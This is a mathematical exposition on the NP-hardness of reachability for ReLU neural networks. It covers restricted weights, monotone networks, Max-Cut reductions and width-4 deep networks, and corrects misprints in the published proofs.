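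The last gadget, the sum gadget, multiplies each clause output by d and adds the results. The output specification requires y = m·d²c⁴. No clause can output more than dc⁴, so y reaches this value only if every clause is true.

If c is less than 1, a true literal would lower the sum by less than dc², so the gadget uses dc⁴ instead of dc² inside the ReLU. Since dc³ is larger than dc⁴, one true literal is again enough, and a false clause gives dc⁴ − dc⁵.

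The network also needs constants such as dc⁴, which are not permitted as biases. It produces them with a chain of identity nodes. The first node has the bias d, and each of the next four connections multiplies the value by −c. The result is dc⁴ because the four minus signs cancel.

### An example, and a slip in the printed formula

Let c = 2 and d = 1, so that the permitted values are −2, 0 and 1. An input of ½ then stands for true and −¼ for false. The normalised value is −2 for a true literal and 0 for a false one, and the clause gadget computes

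16 − 2·ReLU(4 + 4(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)).

A true clause adds 16 to the output y, and a false one adds 8. The four-variable formula has three clauses, so the specification requires y = 3 · 16 = 48. The satisfying assignment (0, 1, 0, 1) corresponds to the inputs −¼, ½, −¼ and ½, together with their negatives, and gives y = 48. The assignment (1, 0, 1, 0) makes the second clause false and gives y = 16 + 8 + 16 = 40.

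The formula used here is the one in the 2021 conference paper. The formula that Sälzer and Lange print in the journal version has the factor −c in front of the literal values instead of c²:

dc⁴ − c·ReLU(dc² − c(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)).

The values r₁, r₂ and r₃ are never positive, so a true literal now *raises* the sum inside the ReLU. For c = 2 and d = 1, the two formulas compare as follows:

| true literals | r₁ + r₂ + r₃ | clause output with c² | clause output as printed |
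|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | −2 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | 16 | −8 |
| 3 | −6 | 16 | −16 |

For c = d = 1, the printed formula gives 0 for a false clause and −1, −2 or −3 for a true one, but the paper's lemma gives 1 for every true clause. The printed formula cannot reach dc⁴ for any choice of c and d, because the number inside the ReLU is always positive. It would therefore turn every Boolean formula into a no instance, the opposite of what happened in 2017.

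This is a misprint, not a gap in the proof, and it doesn't affect the theorem. The lemma is correct for the formula with c², and the journal's description of the whole network still has an identity node where the missing factor −c belongs.

### Depth and repeated values

The network has eight layers by the paper's count, six of them hidden. The clause part needs all of them. The gadgets that fix and pair the inputs finish earlier, so identity nodes pass their results on to the output layer. Each of these nodes multiplies the result by −c, which leaves the required value of 0 unchanged. If the required value were not 0, the specification would have to account for these factors, as it does for y.

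To restrict the weights, Sälzer and Lange use more layers and more outputs. The network has 2n + 1 outputs, two for each variable and one for the clauses.

Theorem 4.7 only partly answers the original objection. The three values are arbitrary, but they repeat exactly from node to node, which would not happen in a trained network. Soltanalian's result on random noise covers weights that do not repeat exactly. The noise applies only to existing connections, at most 14m + 4 parameters in total.

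### Networks without zeros

The networks of Theorem 4.7 use the weight 0 wherever two nodes have no connection. If 0 is not a permitted value, every node must read every node in the layer before it, and every node must have a bias. Theorem 4.8 covers such networks:

Let c be any positive rational number. REACH is NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases are all −c or c, if the specifications may be arbitrary.

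The proof takes the network of Theorem 4.7 with d = c and imitates every zero by letting two contributions cancel.

- **Weights from the inputs.** The input specification requires x̄ᵢ = −xᵢ for every variable, which makes the pairing gadgets unnecessary. A node that should ignore the variable gives both inputs the weight c and receives cxᵢ + cx̄ᵢ = 0. A node that should read xᵢ with the weight c gives x̄ᵢ the weight −c and receives 2cxᵢ.
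- **Weights between later layers.** Every hidden node gets an exact copy. If a later node gives the original the weight c and the copy the weight −c, the two cancel. If it gives both the same weight, it receives the value twice.
- **Biases.** Extra inputs with fixed values cancel unwanted biases. For the first hidden layer, these are −½ and ½ with the weights c and −c. Together they contribute −c, which cancels a bias of c. For later layers, chains of identity nodes carry suitable constants forward.

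Froese and colleagues likewise use an extra input to remove the biases from a network.

The sketch that Sälzer and Lange give for Theorem 4.8 contains a small error in the required output. Every remaining connection now counts double and acts like a weight of 2c or −2c, while the remaining biases are still c. The paper multiplies the old target m·c⁶ by 2⁷, one factor of 2 for each layer after the input. But the constant that determines the target enters the network as a bias in the second hidden layer, and only five connections follow. The correct condition is therefore

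y = 2⁵·m·c⁶.

For c = 1, each true clause contributes 32 to y, not 128. With the larger target, every formula would again become a no instance. The proof must also switch from one clause gadget to the other at c = ½ instead of c = 1, because 2c now plays the role of c. The proof works with these two corrections.

The specifications have to be general only because x̄ᵢ = −xᵢ involves two variables. We can avoid this condition with one more hidden layer. For each input xₖ, add two identity nodes:

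- one with the weight c for xₖ, the weight c for all other inputs and the bias c;
- one with the weight c for xₖ, the weight −c for all other inputs and the bias −c.

Their sum is 2cxₖ because the other terms cancel. Later nodes can use this sum in place of the input, and copies of the two nodes let them ignore it. The pairing gadgets can then check x̄ᵢ = −xᵢ, as in Theorem 4.7. Inputs with fixed values are allowed because fixing a single variable is a simple condition. So REACH is NP-hard for weights and biases −c and c even if both specifications are simple.

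Two is the smallest number of distinct weight and bias values for which reachability is NP-hard, unless P = NP. If all the weights and biases are equal, every node in the first hidden layer receives the same sum, so the network's outputs depend only on the total of its inputs. As this total grows, the outputs either never fall or never rise, so reachability can be decided by comparing intervals.

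### Do the weights have to include a negative number?

All the hardness proofs so far use both positive and negative weights. To see whether this is necessary, suppose that no weight is negative, while the biases may have any sign. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, call such networks monotone, because raising an input can never lower an output. People use them when a prediction should behave this way, such as when the predicted price of a house should not fall as the house gets larger.

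REACH is easy for these networks when they have one output and the specifications are simple. The output is smallest when every input is at its lower bound and largest when every input is at its upper bound. It is continuous, so it also takes every value in between. We run the network on these two inputs and check whether the interval between the two results contains a permitted output.

For example, let

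y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ − ½)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The corner (0, 0) gives 0 and (1, 1) gives 5/2, so the network reaches every output between 0 and 5/2 and no others. The number of corners does not matter here, because only two of them count. If the input specification leaves some inputs unbounded, we can first add the bounds from the section on membership in NP, which do not change the answer.

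Monotone ReLU networks with one output cannot approximate every monotone function because, as Mikulincer and Reichman point out, the functions they compute are also convex. Their example is √x on the interval from 0 to 1, which every such network misses by at least ⅛ somewhere. A convex function lies on or below the line segment joining any two points of its graph, so if the network is within e of √x at 0 and at 1, its value at ¼ is at most ¼ + e. The correct value there is ½, so the error is at least ¼ − e, and e and ¼ − e cannot both be smaller than ⅛.

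The easy case depends on simple input specifications. If the input specification can require x̄ᵢ = 1 − xᵢ, then

ReLU(xᵢ − ½) + ReLU(x̄ᵢ − ½) = |xᵢ − ½|

without any negative weight. The input specification can also contain the clauses as linear inequalities. If every xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, the sum of these distances reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The problem is therefore NP-hard for one output and nonnegative weights if the input specification may be general.

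### Several outputs without negative weights

Reachability is also NP-hard with simple specifications if the network has several outputs. Sälzer and Lange do not cover this case, but we can prove it with another reduction from 3-SAT.

Give every variable X two inputs x and x′, both between −½ and ½. For each variable, the output specification requires

- ReLU(x) + ReLU(x′) ≥ ½
- x + x′ ≤ 0

The second condition prevents x and x′ from both being positive, and the first requires at least one of them to be. The positive one must contribute the whole ½, so it equals ½. The other must then be at most −½, the smallest value in its range, so it equals −½. The only possible pairs are therefore (½, −½) for true and (−½, ½) for false.

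| x, x′ | ReLU(x) + ReLU(x′) | x + x′ | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½, −½ | ½ | 0 | accepted |
| −½, ½ | ½ | 0 | accepted |
| ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | rejected, the sum is too large |
| ¼, ¼ | ½ | ½ | rejected, the sum is too large |
| ¼, −¼ | ¼ | 0 | rejected, the ReLU terms are too small |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | rejected, the ReLU terms are too small |

For each clause, another output adds up x for every literal X and x′ for every literal ¬X. For example, the clause ¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃ gets the output x₁′ + x₂ + x₃′. Every true literal contributes ½ and every false one −½. With k true literals, the sum is k − 3/2, which is at least −½ exactly when at least one literal is true. The specification therefore requires each clause output to be at least −½.

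A satisfying assignment gives an input that meets all these conditions, and every input that meets them describes a satisfying assignment. The network has one hidden layer with 2n ReLU nodes and 2n identity nodes that pass on the inputs. All its weights are 0 or 1, and all its biases are 0.

Each output on its own is still monotone, so checking two corners would settle any single condition. The difficulty comes from the conflict between conditions, since larger inputs help satisfy those with "≥" but can violate x + x′ ≤ 0. If all the conditions had the form "≥", checking the corner with the largest inputs would be enough, however many outputs the network had.

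Two outputs are enough for such a conflict. For clause j, let tⱼ be the sum of the inputs that stand for the *negations* of its literals. For ¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃, this is x₁ + x₂′ + x₃. The sum is 3/2 if the clause is false and at most ½ if it is true. Now let

- y₁ = Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ + xᵢ′) + Σⱼ ReLU(tⱼ − ½)
- y₂ = Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ′)]

and require y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ ≥ n/2. None of the terms of y₁ can be negative, so the first condition forces all of them to be 0. This gives xᵢ + xᵢ′ ≤ 0 for every variable and tⱼ ≤ ½ for every clause. Each bracket in y₂ is then at most ½, and the total reaches n/2 only if every bracket equals ½. Every pair is therefore (½, −½) or (−½, ½), and every clause is true.

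For networks with nonnegative weights and simple specifications, REACH is thus solvable in polynomial time if the network has one output, but NP-hard if it has two, even with a single hidden layer of ReLU nodes.

The version with one output per condition also shows that the negative value in Theorem 4.7 is unnecessary. If we replace every weight 1 with a positive number d, the two layers multiply each output by d². The conditions become "≥ d²/2" for the ReLU terms, "≤ 0" for the sums x + x′ and "≥ −d²/2" for the clauses. REACH is therefore NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, simple specifications, and weights and biases that are all 0 or d.

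## One construction that meets all the limits at once

Each published theorem limits only some features of the network. Theorem 4.1 needs ReLU nodes with three inputs, and Theorems 4.3 and 4.7 need more than one hidden layer. At the end of their 2021 paper, Sälzer and Lange left open whether REACH stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer in which every ReLU node has at most two inputs. They expected such results to be "only of theoretical interest", and their journal version does not address the question.

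The problem stays NP-hard under all the limits at once. The proof is shorter than any of the earlier ones, and it reduces from a graph problem instead of 3-SAT.

### Max-Cut as a network

A graph is a set of vertices and a set of edges, each joining two vertices. A cut divides the vertices into two groups and cuts every edge between the groups. Max-Cut is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a given graph has a cut that cuts at least k edges.

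For a graph with n vertices and q edges, take one input xᵢ for each vertex and two ReLU nodes for each edge, and let

y = Σ [ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all edges {i, j}. At most one of the two terms in a bracket is positive, so the bracket is the distance |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The input specification is 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every i, and the output specification is y ≥ k.

If the graph has a cut with at least k edges, we can set the inputs on one side to 1 and those on the other side to 0. Every edge that crosses the cut then contributes 1 to y and every other edge contributes 0, so y is at least k.

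Conversely, suppose that some input in the box, with entries anywhere between 0 and 1, gives y ≥ k. With the other entries fixed, y is a convex function of x₁, so it is largest at x₁ = 0 or x₁ = 1. We can therefore move x₁ to one of these values without lowering y. We then do the same with x₂ through xₙ, one at a time, until every entry is 0 or 1 and y is still at least k. At such a corner y equals the number of edges in a cut, so the graph has a cut with at least k edges.

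Unlike the reductions from 3-SAT, this network needs no extra nodes to force the inputs to 0 or 1, because no input between the corners gives a larger output than the best corner.

The whole instance has

- one hidden layer, which contains only ReLU nodes, and one output;
- two inputs for every ReLU node;
- the weights −1, 0 and 1, and no biases;
- simple specifications.

The output node still takes input from all 2q ReLU nodes. If we limited it to a fixed number of inputs, only that many ReLU nodes could affect the output, and REACH would be solvable in polynomial time. But we can limit how many ReLU nodes each input feeds without losing NP-hardness. Max-Cut is NP-complete even for graphs in which every vertex has exactly three edges, and in the networks built from these graphs, each input feeds six ReLU nodes.

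### The triangle

The smallest graph that has no cut through all its edges is the triangle. Its network has six ReLU nodes, whose sums are x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃, x₁ − x₃ and their negatives.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | distances along the three edges | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 0, ½, 1 | ½, ½, 1 | 2 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.4 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

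The maximum is 2, so the answer to REACH is yes for k = 2 and no for k = 3. The fourth row shows that a solution need not be a corner. Moving x₂ to either end of its range leaves y at 2 and gives a cut with two edges.

Starting from (½, ½, ½), the rounding procedure first moves x₁ to 0, which raises y from 0 to 1. Moving x₂ to 0 would leave y at 1, but moving it to 1 raises y to 2, so the procedure sets x₂ to 1. Either value of x₃ then gives y = 2.

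### Edges with negative weights

Soltanalian states this argument in a remark, using the same network and also rounding one input at a time, and relates it to earlier constructions by Froese and others. In the closest of these, from 2024, Froese and colleagues use the same pair of ReLU nodes for each edge but multiply the pair by an integer weight, which may be negative. Their theorem already covers the case that Sälzer and Lange left open.

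The question is whether the network can produce a positive output when its inputs are unrestricted. The plain Max-Cut network doesn't help here, because its output can be positive whenever the graph has an edge. With negative weights, the answer depends on the graph's cuts. The corresponding graph problem, Positive Cut, is to find a cut whose edges have a total weight greater than 0.

Negative weights also make y non-convex, so rounding the inputs one at a time no longer works. The proof instead sorts the inputs by size and writes the input vector as a combination of cuts. Each threshold t defines a cut, with the vertices where xᵢ > t on one side and the rest on the other. The edge {i, j} is cut exactly when t lies between xᵢ and xⱼ, a range of length |xᵢ − xⱼ|. As t moves from the smallest input to the largest, it produces finitely many cuts, and y is the sum of their weights, each multiplied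 by the length of the range of t that produces it. If y is positive, at least one cut must have positive weight.

For example, if the edges {1, 2} and {1, 3} of the triangle have weight 1 and the edge {2, 3} has weight −3, the input (0, ½, 1) gives y = ½ + 1 − 3/2 = 0. Thresholds below ½ separate vertex 1 from the other two, which is a cut of weight 2. Thresholds above ½ separate vertex 3, which is a cut of weight −2. Each range has length ½, so the contributions cancel. The input (0, 1, 1) corresponds to the first cut alone and gives y = 2.

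Positive Cut is NP-hard because another problem, Densest Cut, reduces to it. In Densest Cut, the task is to find a cut for which more than a fraction a/b of all pairs of vertices on opposite sides are edges. Give every edge of the graph the weight b − a, and join every other pair of vertices with a new edge of weight −a. (Froese and colleagues use b times these weights, which has the same effect.) If a cut separates P pairs and D of them are edges of the original graph, its weight is

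(b − a)D − a(P − D) = bD − aP,

which is positive exactly when D/P is greater than a/b.

These weights can be large, but we can reduce them to −1, 0 and 1. A cut separates at most n²/4 pairs, so D/P is always a fraction with a denominator of at most n²/4. We can therefore lower a/b to the largest such fraction that does not exceed it without changing the answer. No weight is then greater than n²/4 in absolute value, so we can replace an edge of weight w with |w| copies of its two ReLU nodes, each with output weight 1 or −1, and the network grows only polynomially. REACH with the output specification y ≥ 1 is therefore NP-hard even without an input specification, for networks with one hidden layer, one output, two inputs per ReLU node, weights −1, 0 and 1, and no biases.

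The two networks differ in how hard it is to approximate their maximum over the box. For the plain Max-Cut network, getting within a factor of 2 is easy. Placing the vertices one at a time, each on the side that cuts at least half of its edges to the vertices already placed, gives a cut with at least half of all edges, and y can never exceed q. Getting within some factor closer to 1 is NP-hard, and Soltanalian points out that this would give another way to prove the result on random noise. With negative weights, no constant factor is achievable in polynomial time unless P = NP, because the maximum is at least 1 if a positive cut exists and 0 otherwise.

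In the 2025 network of Froese and colleagues for finding k mutually connected vertices of different colours, every ReLU node likewise reads at most two inputs. The value of each of the k inputs selects a vertex of one colour. The construction numbers the vertices so that no two pairs have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. The sum u of two inputs then identifies a pair of vertices. For every edge whose two numbers add up to w, three ReLU nodes compute

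ReLU(4(u − w + ¼)) − ReLU(8(u − w)) + ReLU(4(u − w − ¼)).

This is a spike of height 1 at u = w, and is 0 wherever u differs from w by ¼ or more. Similar spikes raise the output whenever an input is close to the number of a vertex. The network needs far fewer inputs than the Max-Cut network when k is small, but it needs biases and larger weights.

### Other weights

We can adapt the Max-Cut network to the values −c, 0 and d of Theorem 4.7, for any positive c and d, without adding layers or outputs. For each edge {i, j}, one ReLU node computes ReLU(dxᵢ − cxⱼ) and another computes ReLU(dxⱼ − cxᵢ), both with output weight d. Because d is positive, the output is still convex, so its maximum over any box is still attained at a corner. We still need to check what each edge contributes at the corners.

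Suppose first that c is at least d, and keep the box 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1.

- If both inputs are 0, both ReLU nodes output 0.
- If both are 1, each ReLU node receives d − c, which is not positive, so both output 0 again.
- If one is 1 and the other 0, the two nodes receive d and −c, and together they output d.

Each cut edge therefore adds d² to y and every other edge adds nothing. The output specification is y ≥ k·d².

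If c is less than d, an edge with both inputs at 1 also contributes, because d − c is positive. A corner that cuts fewer edges can then give a larger output. With c = 1 and d = 3, the two ReLU nodes of a cut edge output 3 in total, but those of an edge with both inputs at 1 output 4. The triangle then gives its largest output when all three inputs are 1 and no edge is cut.

A larger box solves this problem. Let every input range from −s to 1 for some positive s. At a corner,

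- an edge with both inputs at −s contributes 0, since its nodes receive −s(d − c);
- an edge with both inputs at 1 contributes 2(d − c);
- a cut edge contributes d + cs, since one node receives d + cs and the other −ds − c.

All these contributions still have to be multiplied by the output weight d. The reward for a cut edge grows with s, while the unwanted contribution stays the same. Choose s so large that

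c(s + 1) > 2(d − c)·q.

Since d is greater than c, d + cs is greater than c(s + 1). One cut edge is therefore worth more than the unwanted contributions of all q edges together. A cut with at least k edges gives y ≥ k·d(d + cs). A corner with at most k − 1 cut edges gives at most

d·[(k − 1)(d + cs) + 2(d − c)q],

which is less than k·d(d + cs). The output specification y ≥ k·d(d + cs) therefore accepts exactly the graphs with a cut of at least k edges. The number s only has to be about 2(d − c)q/c, so it is short enough to write down.

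For the triangle with c = 1 and d = 3, the condition on s becomes s ≥ 12, so s = 12 is large enough.

| inputs at 1 | edges cut | y if the others are 0 | y if the others are −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 2 | 18 | 90 |
| two | 2 | 30 | 102 |
| three | 0 | 36 | 36 |

The specification requires 45 for k = 1, 90 for k = 2 and 135 for k = 3. On the larger box, the network reaches 45 and 90 but not 135, as it should.

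This gives the conclusion of Theorem 4.7 with one hidden layer, one output, and two inputs per ReLU node. The previous section showed that, with one output and simple specifications, the negative value −c is necessary unless P = NP.

### One input per ReLU node

The limit of two inputs per ReLU node cannot be lowered to one. If every ReLU node in the single hidden layer has only one input, the output is a sum f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + b, and we can compute its range over a bounded box as in the previous section. For K ReLU nodes, this takes at most K + 2n evaluations of the functions fᵢ.

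For example, let

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − ½) − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(½ − x₂)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The part that depends on x₁ is 0 at x₁ = 0, −½ at x₁ = ½ and 0 at x₁ = 1, so it ranges from −½ to 0. The part that depends on x₂ ranges from 0 to ½. The network therefore reaches every output from −½ to ½ and no others. If an input has no upper or lower bound, we also check the slope of fᵢ beyond its last switching point in that direction, which tells us whether fᵢ rises or falls without limit.

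In the Max-Cut network, by contrast, the best value for one input depends on the inputs at neighbouring vertices. So unless P = NP, two inputs per ReLU node is the exact boundary between easy and hard for networks with one hidden layer, one output and simple specifications.

The boundary disappears if the input specification can be general, because we can then add an input u for every edge {i, j} and require u = xᵢ − xⱼ. The two ReLU nodes for the edge become ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u), so each has a single input, and the output is unchanged. The input specification now links the vertices, and REACH is NP-hard again.

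## Cutting the network to one input and four neurons per layer

The Max-Cut network has one hidden layer but needs an input for every vertex of the graph. REACH is solvable in polynomial time when the number of inputs and the number of hidden layers are both fixed, so the number of inputs must grow for REACH to be NP-hard in shallow networks. If the depth can grow instead, REACH is NP-hard even with one input and four neurons per layer.

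### Few inputs and few layers

In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of s ReLU nodes, each node's sum is 0 along a line in the plane, and the node is active on one side of that line. The lines divide the plane into regions, each with a single activation pattern.

There are far fewer regions than the 2ˢ conceivable patterns. If we draw the lines one at a time, the j-th line crosses at most j − 1 earlier ones. These divide it into at most j segments, and each segment splits one region in two. The number of regions is therefore at most

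1 + (1 + 2 + … + s) = 1 + s(s + 1)/2.

For 100 nodes this is 5,051, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. With d inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, and the maximum number of regions is the sum of the binomial coefficients "s choose i" for i from 0 to d. For a fixed d, this grows like sᵈ. With 100 nodes, going from two inputs to ten raises the maximum from 5,051 to about 2 · 10¹³.

To decide reachability, we list the regions and solve the linear program for each one's activation pattern, instead of going through all 2ˢ patterns.

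Froese and colleagues extend the method to deeper networks. Within each region that the first layer creates, the sums in the second layer are linear functions of the inputs, so the second layer cuts the region into at most about sᵈ smaller ones, where s is now the largest number of neurons in a layer. With L hidden layers, the running time is s^(Ld) times a polynomial in the instance size. This is polynomial only if both L and d are fixed.

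Depth can in fact produce exponentially many regions even with one input. On the interval from 0 to 1, two ReLU nodes compute the tent function

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it twice gives two tents, and every further application doubles their number. After 50 layers, the network has 100 neurons and its output has 2⁵⁰ linear pieces, about 10¹⁵. This particular network is still easy to analyse, since its output takes every value between 0 and 1. The hardness proof needs a network whose pieces correspond to truth assignments.

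### The theorem for width 4

The width of a network is the number of neurons in each hidden layer. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved in October 2026:

Deciding whether a ReLU network of width 4 outputs 0 for some input x between 0 and 1 is NP-complete.

The network has one input and one output, and all its hidden nodes are ReLU nodes. The input and output specifications are both simple. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the depth grows in proportion to mn.

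Earlier work on dynamical systems had suggested that reachability could stay hard in narrow networks. A deep, narrow network repeatedly transforms a short list of numbers, as a low-dimensional dynamical system does. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016) shows that similar questions about piecewise linear systems are NP-complete or coNP-complete in dimension 2 and above. Dimension differs from width, however, because it counts only the numbers passed from one step to the next, while a network also needs neurons to compute each step.

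### A truth assignment in one number

The reduction writes the assignment into the base-4 digits of x. The i-th digit after the point is 1 if Xᵢ is true and 3 if it is false. With two variables, the four encodings are

- 5/16 (digits 1, 1): both true
- 7/16 (digits 1, 3): only X₁ true
- 13/16 (digits 3, 1): only X₂ true
- 15/16 (digits 3, 3): both false.

Binary digits would not work. The first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½, and a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions. In the base-4 encoding, numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The gap leaves room for a continuous function to rise from 1 to 3:

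lead(x) = 3 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(8x − 4)).

The function lead(x) equals 1 for x ≤ ½ and 3 for x ≥ ¾. Computing it takes two layers, each with one neuron for the calculation and a second to carry x forward. The network then removes the first digit by computing 4x − lead(x), which moves the remaining digits one place to the left. For x = 7/16, the first digit is 1 and the remainder is 7/4 − 1 = ¾, whose first digit is 3.

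### Checking the clauses one after another

A network of width 4 cannot hold n truth values at once, so it reads all the digits again for every clause. To keep them available, it puts each digit back at the end of x after reading it, which restores x to its original value after n steps.

A second number, the flag, records which clauses have failed so far. It starts at 0. For each clause, the network does the following.

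1. It replaces the flag q with ¾ + q/4. This moves the earlier results one base-4 place to the right and puts a 3 in front, which stands for "not yet satisfied".
2. It reads the digits of x in turn. If a digit makes a literal of the clause true and the flag is at least ¾, it subtracts ¾, which turns the leading 3 into 0.

The condition on the flag prevents a second true literal from subtracting another ¾. To test this condition with few neurons, the network combines the literal's value e (0 or 1) and the flag q into one number, e/2 + q/16. This number is at most 1/16 if e = 0 and at least ½ if e = 1, so a continuous function with five linear pieces can return the correct new flag.

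Bournez and colleagues work through the formula

(X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂),

with two literals per clause for brevity. For x = 7/16, where X₁ is true and X₂ is false, the numbers are:

| step | digit read | literal | x afterwards | flag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start of clause 1 | | | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| X₁ | 1 | X₁ is true | 13/16 | 0 |
| X₂ | 3 | ¬X₂ is true | 7/16 | 0 |
| start of clause 2 | | | 7/16 | 3/4 |
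| X₁ | 1 | ¬X₁ is false | 13/16 | 3/4 |
| X₂ | 3 | X₂ is false | 7/16 | 3/4 |

The final flag has the base-4 digits 3 and 0, so the second clause is false and the first is true. For x = 13/16, the first clause is false instead, and the final flag is 3/16, with the digits 0 and 3. The satisfying assignments, 5/16 and 15/16, both give a flag of 0. A last group of layers reads the flag digit by digit and counts the 3s, which gives the number of false clauses.

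This part of the network needs only three neurons per layer: one for x, one for the flag and one for intermediate results.

### Inputs that encode no assignment

The input can be any real number between 0 and 1, and most of these numbers encode nothing. As in the 2017 proof, such inputs can make an unsatisfiable formula count as satisfied. For example, the input 67/128 does this for X ∧ ¬X, which has one variable and one literal per clause. This number lies in the gap, so lead(x) is 19/16 instead of 1 or 3, and the literal X gets the value 29/32. The combined number for the flag is then 29/64 + 3/64 = ½, where the five-piece function is 0, so the first clause counts as true. The rotation turns x into 77/64, which the network treats as a 3, so ¬X also counts as true and the final flag is 0.

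Preprocessing cannot turn every input into a valid encoding without mapping them all to the same one. As Bournez and colleagues point out in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, this is because the encodings are isolated points and a continuous function on an interval cannot jump between them. The network can, however, check whether an input is valid and add a penalty to the output if it is not.

For this it uses the function

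- F(x) = 4x − 1 for ¼ ≤ x < ½
- F(x) = 4x − 3 for ¾ ≤ x ≤ 1
- F(x) = 1 for all other x between 0 and 1.

F removes a leading 1 or 3 and sends every number with another leading digit to 1. Since F(1) = 1, a number that reaches 1 stays there. After n applications, the result is 0 exactly for the 2ⁿ valid encodings. For n = 2:

| x | F(x) | F(F(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| 7/16 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 15/16 | 3/4 | 0 |
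| 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3/8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 67/128 | 1 | 1 |

The same small function works at every step, so the network can test for 2ⁿ points with a number of layers proportional to n. The points form an early stage of a fractal in which each point splits into two at the next stage, hence the paper's title.

### Repairing the jumps

F jumps from 1 to 0 at ¼ and at ¾, so no ReLU network can compute it. Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep descent over an interval of length ε just before the jump. The resulting function F_ε is continuous, and two neurons per layer can compute it.

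The valid encodings still give 0 after n applications, but so do some other inputs. For n = 2, the input ¼ − ε/4 lies on the first descent. F_ε maps it to ¼, and a second application gives 0. Eight inputs give 0 after two applications: the four encodings, two points just below ¼ and two just below ¾.

Every false zero lies within ε of a shorter encoding, such as ¼, which has only the digit 1. A filter completes these numbers by reading n digits with *lead* and copying them into a new number. Once nothing remains of the old number, *lead* gives 1, so the filter fills the empty places with 1s. It turns ¼ − ε/4 into 5/16, which is a valid encoding, and ¾ − ε/4 into 13/16 − ε/2, which is extremely close to a valid encoding.

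This closeness has to survive the clause checks, where every digit shift can multiply an error by 4. The construction therefore uses

ε = 4^(−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)).

For two variables and two clauses, this is 4⁻²⁰, or about 9 · 10⁻¹³. The number of digits in ε grows only polynomially, so the reduction can write it down. But the weights are no longer simple, because the slope of the descent is −1/ε.

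The published calculation of ε contains a small slip. It uses 16 as the largest factor by which a step of the clause check can multiply an error, but an error in x can affect the flag by a factor of 32. The chosen ε is still small enough when mn ≥ 2, because the effects of all mn steps add up to a total factor below 11 · 4^(mn), which is less than the 16^(mn) used in the calculation.

### The complete network

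The network runs through four stages. Its neurons hold the following numbers, where the penalty is the result of applying F_ε n times to the original input:

| stage | first neuron | second neuron | third neuron | fourth neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| measure validity | x | current value of F_ε | intermediate results | unused |
| filter the digits | rest of x | copied digits | intermediate results | penalty |
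| check the clauses | filtered x | flag | intermediate results | penalty |
| count the failures | rest of the flag | count | intermediate results | penalty |

The output is the count plus the penalty, and neither is ever negative. If an assignment satisfies the formula, its encoding has penalty 0 and count 0, so the network outputs 0.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is at least ½ for every x between 0 and 1. This is clear if the penalty is at least ½. If the penalty is smaller, there are two cases.

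- F_ε never used a steep descent. The first n digits of x are then all 1 or 3, and the filter removes whatever follows them. The clause check receives a valid encoding, so the count is at least 1.
- F_ε used a descent at some step. Then x lies within ε of a number that has at most n digits, all of them 1 or 3. The filter would turn this number into a valid encoding by filling any empty places with 1s, and the count for that encoding is at least 1. By the choice of ε, the count for x differs from this by at most 1/16, so it is at least 15/16.

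In the example with two clauses, the input 0.45 illustrates the first case. Its penalty is 0.2, since F gives first 0.8 and then 0.2. The filter turns the input into 7/16, which makes one clause false, so the output is 1.2.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* uses a different construction to prove that reachability is NP-complete for width-4 networks with four inputs between 0 and 1. Bournez and colleagues build a network that simulates a Turing machine, with the machine's tape encoded in base-4 digits. One of the four neurons becomes positive as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit, and it stays positive.

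### Bounds and approximate answers

Because of the gap between 0 and ½, the corresponding safety question, whether a width-4 network satisfies N(x) ≥ ½ for *every* x between 0 and 1, is coNP-complete.

Deciding whether |N(x)| stays at or below a given bound is also hard, even for the bound ⅛. To show this, Bournez and colleagues change the output y to ReLU(¼ − y), whose maximum is ¼ if the formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise. They state in the proof that y is always either 0 or at least ½. This cannot be true for a satisfiable formula if y is also ½ or more somewhere, because y is continuous and so takes all values in between. The result needs only that y is never negative and that it is at least ½ everywhere for unsatisfiable formulas.

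The smallest output is also hard to approximate. If every clause has three different variables, a random assignment makes each clause false with probability ⅛, so some assignment makes at most m/8 clauses false. Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment makes almost m/8 clauses false. The same hardness holds for the network if we multiply the penalty by m, because a penalty of ½ or more on an invalid input then becomes at least m/2. For every constant η > 0, it is therefore NP-hard to distinguish networks whose minimum on the interval is 0 from those whose minimum is at least (⅛ − η)m. For example, η = 1/40 gives a minimum of at least m/10 in the second case.

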